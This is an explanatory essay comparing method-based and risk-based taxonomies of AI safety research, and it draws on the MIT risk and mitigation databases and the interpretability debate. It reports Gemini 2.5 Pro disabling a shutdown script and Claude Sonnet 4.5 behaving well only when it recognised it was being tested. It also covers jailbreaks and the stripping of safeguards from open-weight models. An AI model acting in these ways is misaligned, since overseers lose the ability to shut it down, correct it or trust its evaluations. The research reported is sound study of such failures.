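# Sorting AI safety research by method or by risk, and what each leaves out

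## What does it mean to sort AI safety research by method or by risk?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes mathematical work on hypothetical agents, experiments on today's language models, and proposals for regulation. People who want to fund, survey or join the field need a way to divide it up, and two ways are common. A method-based list groups research by technique, such as interpretability or robustness. A risk-based list groups it by harm or route to harm, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen, or a model pursuing a goal that its developer never gave it.

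Both kinds of list can cover the same papers. A study of how to detect deception from a model's internal computations goes under interpretability on a method-based list and under misalignment on a risk-based one. Either list works for finding a paper, but neither shows all the missing research, because each makes one sort of gap easy to see and another very hard to see.

### Three techniques and three classes of risk

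Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. This is needed because programmers don't write a modern model's rules, so they can't look them up. Instead, an automatic training process adjusts a very large network of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes an older style of interpretability work, which showed which parts of an input most influenced an output, from mechanistic interpretability, which follows the intermediate computations and aims at a fuller causal account. Researchers hope that knowing roughly what algorithm a model runs will let them predict its behaviour better and steer it.

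Robustness research tries to keep a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs. For a driving system trained in California, snow is an unusual input. One example of a hostile input is a "jailbreak", a prompt that a user writes to get a model past its safety training. Developers commonly respond to jailbreaks with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to withstand them, but attackers then find new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions one effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

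Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system gives an answer, a second system (often a copy of the first) keeps challenging it, and a person who could not have judged the answer unaided decides who won the argument. Such schemes are hard to test because the cases that matter are those in which nobody knows the right answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, let the supervisor try the technique, and have the expert grade the result. A technique that does well there may also do well where no expert exists.

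Among the risks, misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for example through fraud or a cyberattack. Misalignment is an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, as a tendency to conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of users or of society as a whole. By their definition, a model that does exactly what its developer intended could still be misaligned.

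Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. Suppose an AI company cuts its testing time because its rivals have cut theirs. A more careful chief executive might only lose customers to those rivals. The related term "systemic risk" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures rather than directly from what AI can do. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from powerful general-purpose models. A model that helps someone build a pathogen can therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while their report would class that risk as malicious use.

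### A table with invented numbers

A cross-table, with methods as rows and risks as columns, shows which work bears on which risk. The example here is a small field of 180 papers, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Robustness | 65 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
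| Total | 80 | 100 | 0 | 180 |

Nobody in this field is working on structural risk, but a method-based survey would not show this. It would report only the row totals in the right-hand column (60, 80 and 40 papers), and the field would look well covered because every method has a respectable number of papers. Those totals are compatible with any number of papers on structural risk from 0 to 180.

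Now take a different field of the same size.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 55 | 10 | 90 |
| Robustness | 45 | 25 | 20 | 90 |
| Scalable oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 30 | 180 |

A risk-based survey would report the column totals in the bottom row, and again every heading would have papers under it. Misalignment would appear to be the best covered, with 80 papers. The totals would not show that none of those 80 deals with how people could supervise work they cannot check, which is a large part of what might go wrong with a very capable system.

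Printing both sets of totals would reveal the empty column and the empty row, but not the counts in individual cells. The first table has ten papers on interpretability against misuse. That count could be zero with every total unchanged if interpretability had 60 papers on misalignment, and robustness had 75 on misuse and 5 on misalignment.

A zero in the table depends on which rows its maker included. All three rows above are technical, and if a fourth row for law and institutional design held 40 papers on structural risk, that column would no longer be empty. Some zeros are also appropriate, since nobody expects training against jailbreaks to prevent a collapse in wages. One paper may bear on two risks, so whoever counts has to either split it between cells or let the totals exceed the number of papers. An empty row or column is a reason to ask why it is empty, and people in other fields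 may already be handling the problem.

### Real lists, 2016 to 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, fits neither axis cleanly. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect) or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). The designer may have a good objective but no practical way to check it often (the problem of scalable oversight). Or the objective may be fine and the trouble comes from learning, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe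 exploration) or carries its office habits onto a factory floor, where they fail (distributional shift).

All five problems fall within one column, accidents. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out the others, writing that they support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but leaving it to other researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each case that the framework did not address. A scheme built on stages of technical design can classify design errors, but real cases also involve people outside the design team.

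*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), published five years after the first list, sorts machine learning (ML) safety research under four headings. Robustness covers building models that withstand attackers and very unusual events. Monitoring covers detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour. Alignment covers building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers using machine learning against broader risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks. This list is much closer to sorting by method, since each heading names a kind of thing to build and applies to several risks. For example, detectors built for monitoring can warn an operator of a malfunction and can also flag a new kind of misuse.

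One of their examples shows how a method heading can hide a risk. Under robustness, they cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Treated as a robustness problem, the crash calls for trading systems that cope better with rare events. Someone sorting by risk could just as well call it structural, because the damage came from many systems reacting to one another. In their introduction, they also list competitive pressure as a source of hazard, citing the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, but they don't name it in any of their four headings.

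Hendrycks later led a paper that sorts by risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause. AI races are the structural cause, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody benefits. Organizational risks are accidents like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. Rogue AIs, which escape their makers' control, are the cause internal to the technology. The suggested remedies look quite different from the research directions of 2021. They include better biosecurity and legal liability for developers against malicious use, and regulation and international coordination against races. For rogue AIs, the paper suggests technical research, since it describes these problems as more technical than the rest.

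Much of the difference between a list by method and a list by risk probably depends on the intended readers. One researcher listed by method in 2021 and by risk in 2023. According to a footnote in the later paper, it is for a wide audience, while most of the group's writing is for empirical AI researchers. A list by method helps a graduate student choose what to build, and a list by risk shows a minister what could go wrong.

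Those three lists are out of date, but their headings are still in use. A more recent method-based list is *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a forum post by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The post states openly that its categories follow research areas and not threat models, which are accounts of who or what might cause harm and how. Its eight headings are alignment, security, robustness, interpretability, formal methods, evaluation and deployment, model governance, and "socio-technical factors". They contain 31 topics, one of which, societal impact, covers climate, democracy and economics together. The post treats socio-technical factors only briefly, because the list is for technical safety work, and asks readers for additions. One reader responded with a spreadsheet of the whole taxonomy, plus blank columns for others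 to fill in. The first column, a start on sorting the topics by risk, was for whether work on a topic helps to reduce global catastrophic or existential risks.

Risk-based lists of the same period mostly agree on a few broad classes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's list from that year uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The lists agree less than these labels suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues treated racing between developers as a full risk class in 2023, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it outside its three classes, in a separate section with accidents, indifference and collective action problems. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many earlier lists, exists largely because those lists classify the same risks in so many different ways.

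Bengio and colleagues sort by both risk and method in one document. Their second chapter groups eight topics, from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A section of the third chapter groups 17 technical safeguards by whether they make a model safer, monitor and control it once it is in use, or trace its effects in the wider world. The table of safeguards has a row for each technique but no columns for the risks, though some descriptions mention them. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves which of the 17 would help with labour markets.

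The risks covered by that report also changed between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refers readers to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026 and covers seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). One domain includes environmental implications and another includes human rights, but copyright does not appear in any of the seven domain names. The panel's report therefore covers some of the topics the 2026 edition dropped, but a reader would need both reports to see how much.

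### Headings that belong to both axes

"Alignment" is the least consistently used label. In 2021 it referred to the goal of making models that pursue human values. In the CHAI postdoc's taxonomy it is a heading for techniques, such as debate and training on people's ratings of a model's answers. The same heading also covers failures such as reward hacking and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing something else. The first category of a list meant to sort by research area is therefore partly sorted by risk. Bengio and colleagues instead define alignment as a tendency of a model. A count of "alignment papers" would include different work under each of these three usages.

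This confusion shows when other writers borrow a list. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) takes the four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues called problems in 2021 and presents them as approaches to a single problem of safety and security. It then discusses alignment separately, as part of another hard problem. Both treatments are defensible. A rough test of whether a heading names an aim is whether two quite different techniques could serve it. Debate and mechanistic interpretability could both serve alignment, so alignment in that sense is an aim and belongs among the columns. Debate is plainly a technique, so it belongs among the rows.

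Scalable oversight has gone from a category of risk to a category of method. For Amodei and colleagues in 2016, it was a problem: the effort required to check what a system does. By the time Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote, it was a research field with a stock of techniques. When people make progress on a problem, its name naturally comes to refer to their work on it. A problem can therefore appear on both kinds of list once it has attracted a method, but until then it can appear only among the risks.

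"Systemic safety" is partly a category for whatever fits nowhere else. The other three headings of 2021 concern the model: how it withstands shocks, what it is doing, and what its objectives are. Systemic safety covers what surrounds the model, which later papers have interpreted in very different ways. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) understands it as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system, while *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* discusses traditional software security under it. The heading also has content of its own, the use of machine learning for defence, and it made room for matters that the 2016 list had left out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* attributes the greater breadth of the 2021 list to systemic safety and monitoring.

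### What belongs to the field at all

Sorting AI safety research requires first deciding what counts as AI safety research, and that definition can also be based on either harms or methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition based on harms, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on algorithmic bias therefore qualifies on the same terms as work on bioterrorism. They think that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field often behaves as though it were false.

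They find two narrower ideas of the field in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits it, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them. Adopting the Catastrophic Conception would remove columns from the cross-table. Adopting the Engineering Conception would remove rows, including theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

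Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three conceptions of the field by whether they explain why its typical research programmes belong together and whether they help to reduce harm. Their argument about explanation is strong, because robustness and interpretability concern present systems as much as future ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so separating social from catastrophic harms divides problems that have a common cause.

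Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that rule out some harms or methods in advance, and conclude that the unrestricted community would do better. That follows almost from the description, provided the community's rankings are right. But actual funders have to compare a paper on biased hiring software with a paper on power-seeking agents by guessing about events that may be decades away or may never happen. A narrow remit can be an easy way to avoid such comparisons, which nobody makes well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority under their definition. They reply that it would keep its priority if it deserved to on merit, but they suspect it would not. Much depends on that suspicion, and they give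 little argument for it.

Even the wide definition leaves things out, as they acknowledge. On their account, AI safety does not cover whether a company or a state may legitimately hold a certain power over people, or justice for those whom an AI system has already harmed, because neither is, on the face of it, a question about preventing harm. Research that serves several purposes can still belong to several fields at once.

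### What a list decides

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. They also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Divisions inside the field have similar effects. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, groups work under assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. A government that planned its spending around those three aims would hire differently from one that planned around misuse and misalignment.

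Funders also use such divisions when they invite proposals. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. Two of the groups, adversarial machine learning and model transparency, were families of methods, while another covered sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, which is closer to a risk. A team with a new interpretability benchmark could quickly find a matching research area, but a team that wanted to study how competition between AI companies shortens safety testing had none and would first have had to argue that its subject belonged in the call.

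The call was for technical work, and Open Philanthropy supported AI governance through a separate programme, so the funder had not necessarily overlooked competition. But a later survey that sorts those grants by the call's own areas will have no category for structural risk, which is harder to notice than a category listed with zero grants.

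## What does a list of methods hide?

A method-based list is made up of things people know how to do, so it leaves out problems that nobody knows how to work on. Open Philanthropy's call similarly had no entry for competition between AI companies.

### Problems that never get an entry

A group led from MIT ran into this difficulty when it tried to collect the actions organisations could take against AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* in July 2025, and Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues published a revised version under the same main title in December 2025.

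The team picked 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a California bill that the governor vetoed. They copied out every mitigation, meaning an action that makes a risk less likely or less severe, 831 in all. They sorted these into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories. Many of the actions are not research techniques, but the taxonomy groups them mostly by what somebody does, not by which harm it prevents, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a method-based list.

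Of the 831 mitigations, 815 (98%) fitted into a category. That percentage measures coverage of proposed actions, not of risks. The team added an item to the database only if it met their definition of a mitigation, so a document that described a danger at length but proposed no mitigation would add no entries.

Some of the 16 mitigations that fit no category were about communication, such as "avoiding hype". Others were broad conditions like "safety culture", which Saeri and colleagues found hard to turn into separate actions. Safety culture went unclassified even though one of the 13 documents treats it as a core part of managing the risks of the most capable systems.

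In July, the MIT AI Risk Initiative explained the cause more directly, writing that classifying mitigations "naturally privileges observable actions", much like searching for lost keys only under the streetlight. It named some factors that deserve study but fit poorly with that focus: less competitive pressure within and between organisations, staff who feel safe criticising unsafe practice, and how well a company carries out the safety measures it has adopted.

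Conflict of interest protections, with eight mitigations from three documents, are probably the subcategory closest to competitive pressure. Examples include limits on financial stakes and protection from shareholder pressure. A company could adopt all of them and still face pressure from rivals that test less.

The MIT group also maintains the AI Risk Repository, which lists risks whether or not anyone has a remedy for them, so a reader who uses both can see which risks lack mitigations. But Saeri and colleagues suggest that managers use the mitigation taxonomy to assess what their organisations can do. A manager who used only that taxonomy could check off all 23 items without coming across competitive pressure.

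### What the counts measure

The scan's counts don't measure how well people are dealing with each problem, though they are easy to misread that way. These are some of the largest and smallest subcategories.

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
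| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |

Testing and auditing in this table covers everything from benchmarks and outside audits to rewards for people who report bugs. The count doesn't show which risks the mitigations address, so most of the 127 could concern the same one. An official who glanced at the table might conclude that testing is in good shape and that alignment has been forgotten, but the counts don't support either conclusion.

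Risk management is a very broad heading. The MIT team warns that an organisation could take nearly any action against AI risks and believe, or claim, that it was practising risk management. All 13 documents mention risk management, but when an earlier survey asked experts about some 50 safety practices, enterprise risk management had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 26%.

The nine entries under model alignment are weak evidence that it is neglected, although the team drew special attention to them in July because alignment matters so much for catastrophic risks. NIST and the British government supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, so the totals partly reflect how finely these two sources divided their advice. One entry can also cover a great deal of work. Model alignment includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.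 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes safety training of this kind as a core component of modern language models.

Only five of the 13 documents had any entry under alignment, which is more telling, though Saeri and colleagues chose the documents by judgement rather than through a systematic search. They caution that frequency doesn't show importance or adoption. The same caution applies to counts of research papers, such as a 2024 count of AI companies' safety papers.

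The counts would be more informative if each mitigation were listed with the risk it addresses. Saeri and colleagues report that many mitigations did not specify a risk, and they call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step. But by their own tally, seven of the 13 source documents explicitly tie mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly and four not at all. The seven supplied 539 mitigations, about 65% of the total, and the four only 71. The share with a named risk could be lower than 65%, because a document that ties some of its mitigations to risks may not do so for all of them. The database had fields only for an identifier, a name and a description, so it kept a source's information about risks only if that information appeared in one of those fields.

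The team tried sorting mitigations by risk, by stage of risk management, by stage of a system's life, by who acts, and by whether the action targets the technology or people's behaviour. They settled on a mixture of the life-cycle and technology-or-people schemes because it accommodated the most mitigations. That criterion favours sorting by method. Every mitigation is an action by definition, but many are described without naming a risk, so a risk-based scheme was likely to leave more of them unsorted.

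### Safeguards that fail together

Even a list that matched every safeguard to a risk would not show that the safeguards are enough. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't evaluate how effective mitigations are, what they cost or how they interact.

How safeguards interact can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a company has three filters that each stop 90% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same 10% of attacks beats every filter, one in ten gets through. A list of the company's methods would be the same in both cases.

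Safeguards often share a weakness. Barez and colleagues review several that work without looking inside a model: filters on its inputs and outputs, standing instructions in its prompt, extra training to refuse harmful requests, and removal of dangerous material from its training data. If the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, a user can delete the filters and the instructions. Further training can also bring back behaviour that the refusal training had only suppressed, and this may happen by accident when someone adapts the model for an unrelated task.

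Of the four safeguards, only the filtered training data remains. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which fairly small models trained on such data stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on material about biological threats. But a model that never learned dangerous facts may be able to look them up online.

Researchers disagree about whether safety work needs to produce a complete solution. In the comments on a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one person complained that whole parts of the field don't even aspire to solve misalignment. Others replied that they don't expect anything to solve it, that modest measures can still cut the risk a lot, and that most progress happens this way. This is a good defence of modest measures, but it assumes that their effects add up, and ten measures that all fail against the same attack reduce the risk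 from it no more than one would.

### A technique that lost its first reason

The DeepMind post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also shows how researchers can keep using a technique after dropping their original reason for adopting it. It explains why the team gave up its guiding aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

Part of that effort had gone into sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. They score the network on how few features it needs and how accurately it rebuilds the original activity from them.

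Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on these networks, and researchers found designs that scored better. But unless the error was zero, the team couldn't tell what a lower error meant for anything they cared about. They learned far more by trying the technique on specific tasks. They had predicted that a detector built on a few clear features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Attempts to make models unlearn things also went poorly.

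Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model has learned any facts about a particular person or thing. The team still cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

A survey of methods from this period would have shown interpretability thriving. Introducing an interview with Nanda in September 2025, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how work can continue without much practical benefit. Reviewers may accept a paper for a new method alone and dismiss an application as mere engineering. Researchers also tend to compare their methods with one another rather than with simple alternatives such as rewording the prompt.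 Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

Lists don't record changes of mind like this one. One commenter, who had worked on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, thanked Nanda for the post and added that "most people pivot quietly". He also wrote that he had excluded interpretability from that 2021 list because he was sceptical of it. The list has four headings and gives no sign of that judgement.

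### Start from the problem, or aim for full understanding?

Nanda and colleagues now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models behaving differently when someone is testing them. They then look for a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

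Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on just two contrasting prompts, extracted a direction that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it from the model's activity. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler technique.

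The result is impressive but not conclusive, because the subtraction itself might have made the model misbehave. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unlikely.

In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. Although the team works on interpretability, it never looked at the model's internals here, and a method-based survey could reasonably file the work under interpretability, evaluation or neither.

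Starting from problems can also go wrong, because people can get good at a proxy without solving the problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would get a top score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full reverse engineering, as a personal view, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each print gives a little information, but the programmer can stay wrong about the program for a long time. A proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who understand why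 a safety measure works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

Gao answers the charge of poor progress by comparing two results. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model by identifying a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce the behaviour. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and that researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

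One commenter on Gao's post thought people could not fully understand a model because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter asked why an approach that aims only for a more robust partial understanding shouldn't be called pragmatic. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training a model against a warning signal also rewards it for hiding whatever triggers the signal. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade in this way and would let developers fix the cause.

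The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Gao also wants good empirical feedback, and Nanda and colleagues think reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. They differ over how to judge its progress. Nanda and colleagues would look at how much it helps with tasks, while Gao would put its explanations through increasingly strict tests.

Much of this depends on timing. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years and expect that, if advanced AI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Someone who expects a different kind of system, or a longer wait, has more reason to seek understanding that might carry over to later systems. The problem-first approach has produced better results on leading models so far. But no one has shown that it could rule out a hidden goal in a model, which supporters of full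 understanding most want to do.

The field had not settled the matter by late 2026. In May, Orgad and colleagues argued that researchers should evaluate interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They also allowed for work with no immediate use, partly in response to Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines a paper that described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. The experiments did not strictly support that wording, but the evidence was strong, partly because several groups replicated it and the setting was a constrained mathematical one, unlike that of leading language models.

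In November, Barez and colleagues described six orientations in interpretability, including the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, and judged that none was best for every purpose. They rated the pragmatic approach high on scalability and medium on robustness to deception, and the ambitious approach low on scalability and high on robustness to deception. These ratings are judgements, and the ambitious approach received its high rating for robustness although its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They did not settle how to divide money and people among the six.

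### What method lists are good for

Even a team that starts from problems has to consider what its members are good at. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, and list their own strengths as working with model internals, investigating a single behaviour in depth and testing hypotheses about complicated systems. Someone with five years of this experience can switch from studying deception to studying sabotage fairly easily, but not to competition law. A method-based list helps funders and research managers because it matches the way people acquire skills.

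Results also carry over between risks. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can help detect either a user's attempt at misuse or deception by the model. A list sorted by risk would separate these uses, so a researcher working on one could miss the other. Failures carry over too. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than expected on unfamiliar data, which was a warning to anyone planning to use them, whatever the risk.

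The best argument for method lists is that general tools may help against harms nobody has foreseen, whereas a risk can be listed only after someone has thought of it. Researchers found the internal signal for familiar people and things while using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts. Barez and colleagues cite work on models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, in which internal features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did.

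Evaluation awareness is a partial example. Researchers had predicted it for years but saw little of it before 2025. By then they already had methods for steering a model by changing its internal activity, and Anthropic's team could adapt one before Sonnet 4.5's release. A list of risks could have included the problem earlier, but it would not have provided a remedy without the general technique.

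But this argument can justify almost any technique for almost any length of time, since a harm that would make the technique useful may always turn up later. Nanda and colleagues guard against this by limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks, after which a researcher should look for a task that tests what they have found. Two weeks may be too short for the kind of understanding Gao wants, but a longer programme could set a later date for the same check.

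These tools also generalize only across failures of the models themselves. A probe that works on deception may well work on a failure nobody has yet imagined, if that failure leaves a trace in the model's internal activity. But it can't detect a risk that arises outside the model, such as a rival company's decision to halve its testing budget.

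## What does a list of risks hide?

A risk-based list can include a rival company's decision to halve its testing budget, because an entry doesn't need a remedy. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a competitive dynamics category for AI developers or states that race one another and release unsafe systems as a result. But risk lists also miss things, including harms nobody has listed yet and research that isn't tied to a single harm.

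### How MIT compiled its list

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a good place to look for these gaps because it combines 74 documents that classify AI risks in general. The team collected 17,288 records from databases, reference lists and experts. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from reviewers' choices, and stopped when the rest looked unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

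The March 2026 revision of the paper puts the total at 1,725 risks. Many overlap, because the team copied out each document's categories and subcategories, and different documents often cover the same danger. The same word can also refer to different dangers. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on its citizens.

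The team sorted the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system's release. Each of these questions also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The domain taxonomy records the kind of harm. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
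- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

If a scammer uses AI to imitate someone's voice and get money from their parents, the cause is a human acting intentionally after the AI's release, and the subdomain is fraud. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the cause is an AI system acting unintentionally after release, and the subdomain is false information.

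The team built both taxonomies by revising existing schemes until they could sort the risks in the database. About 87% of the entries fitted the domain taxonomy. The rest, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation", lacked detail or weren't risks by the team's definition. The causal taxonomy has no option for harm that many actors produce together, which is one point in a longer dispute over whether the categories of accident and misuse leave out structural causes of harm.

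### Harms that arrive late

The average source document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered 1 and the broadest covered 20.

A list for one type of system can reasonably leave some subdomains out, and thirteen of the documents are about large language models and four are about artificial general intelligence. The danger is that a reader will treat such a list as complete. When MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced the first release, Slattery worried that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews would develop "collective blind spots".

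A third is probably also too high. The 24 subdomains come from published lists, so they leave out any harm that none of those lists include. If six subdomains were missing, the average document would cover 8 of 30, or 27%.

A review with a slightly different search could easily have missed some subdomains. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of the documents, and the welfare and rights of AI systems appear in only two (3%). These percentages don't measure how serious either problem is.

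The taxonomy has changed slowly. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) gives 23 subdomains for December 2024, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives 24 a year later. The new one is probably multi-agent risks, which is numbered last in the last domain. The two releases of 2025 added 18 source documents and several hundred entries, but only this one subdomain. Perhaps the existing subdomains already covered nearly everything people were worried about, or they may be so broad that new worries fit into them unnoticed. For example, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" could include almost anything a future model learns to do.

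The team's rules also delay the listing of new harms. They exclude documents about a single category of risk, so a new danger can't enter the repository through the paper that identifies it. Somebody else has to include the danger in a general list first, and then the MIT team has to learn of that list. The December 2025 update added a British government paper from 2023, although most of its risks were probably in the database already. These rules suit a review of classifications, but they make the repository a poor source of early warnings.

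### The harms that companies measure

Once a harm is on an official list, companies may have to measure it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most capable models and lists four systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm under the Act, that companies signing the Code must always assess. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is large-scale cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means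 using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. They start by compiling possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include privacy, mental health, the environment and concentration of power. Signatories then study the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

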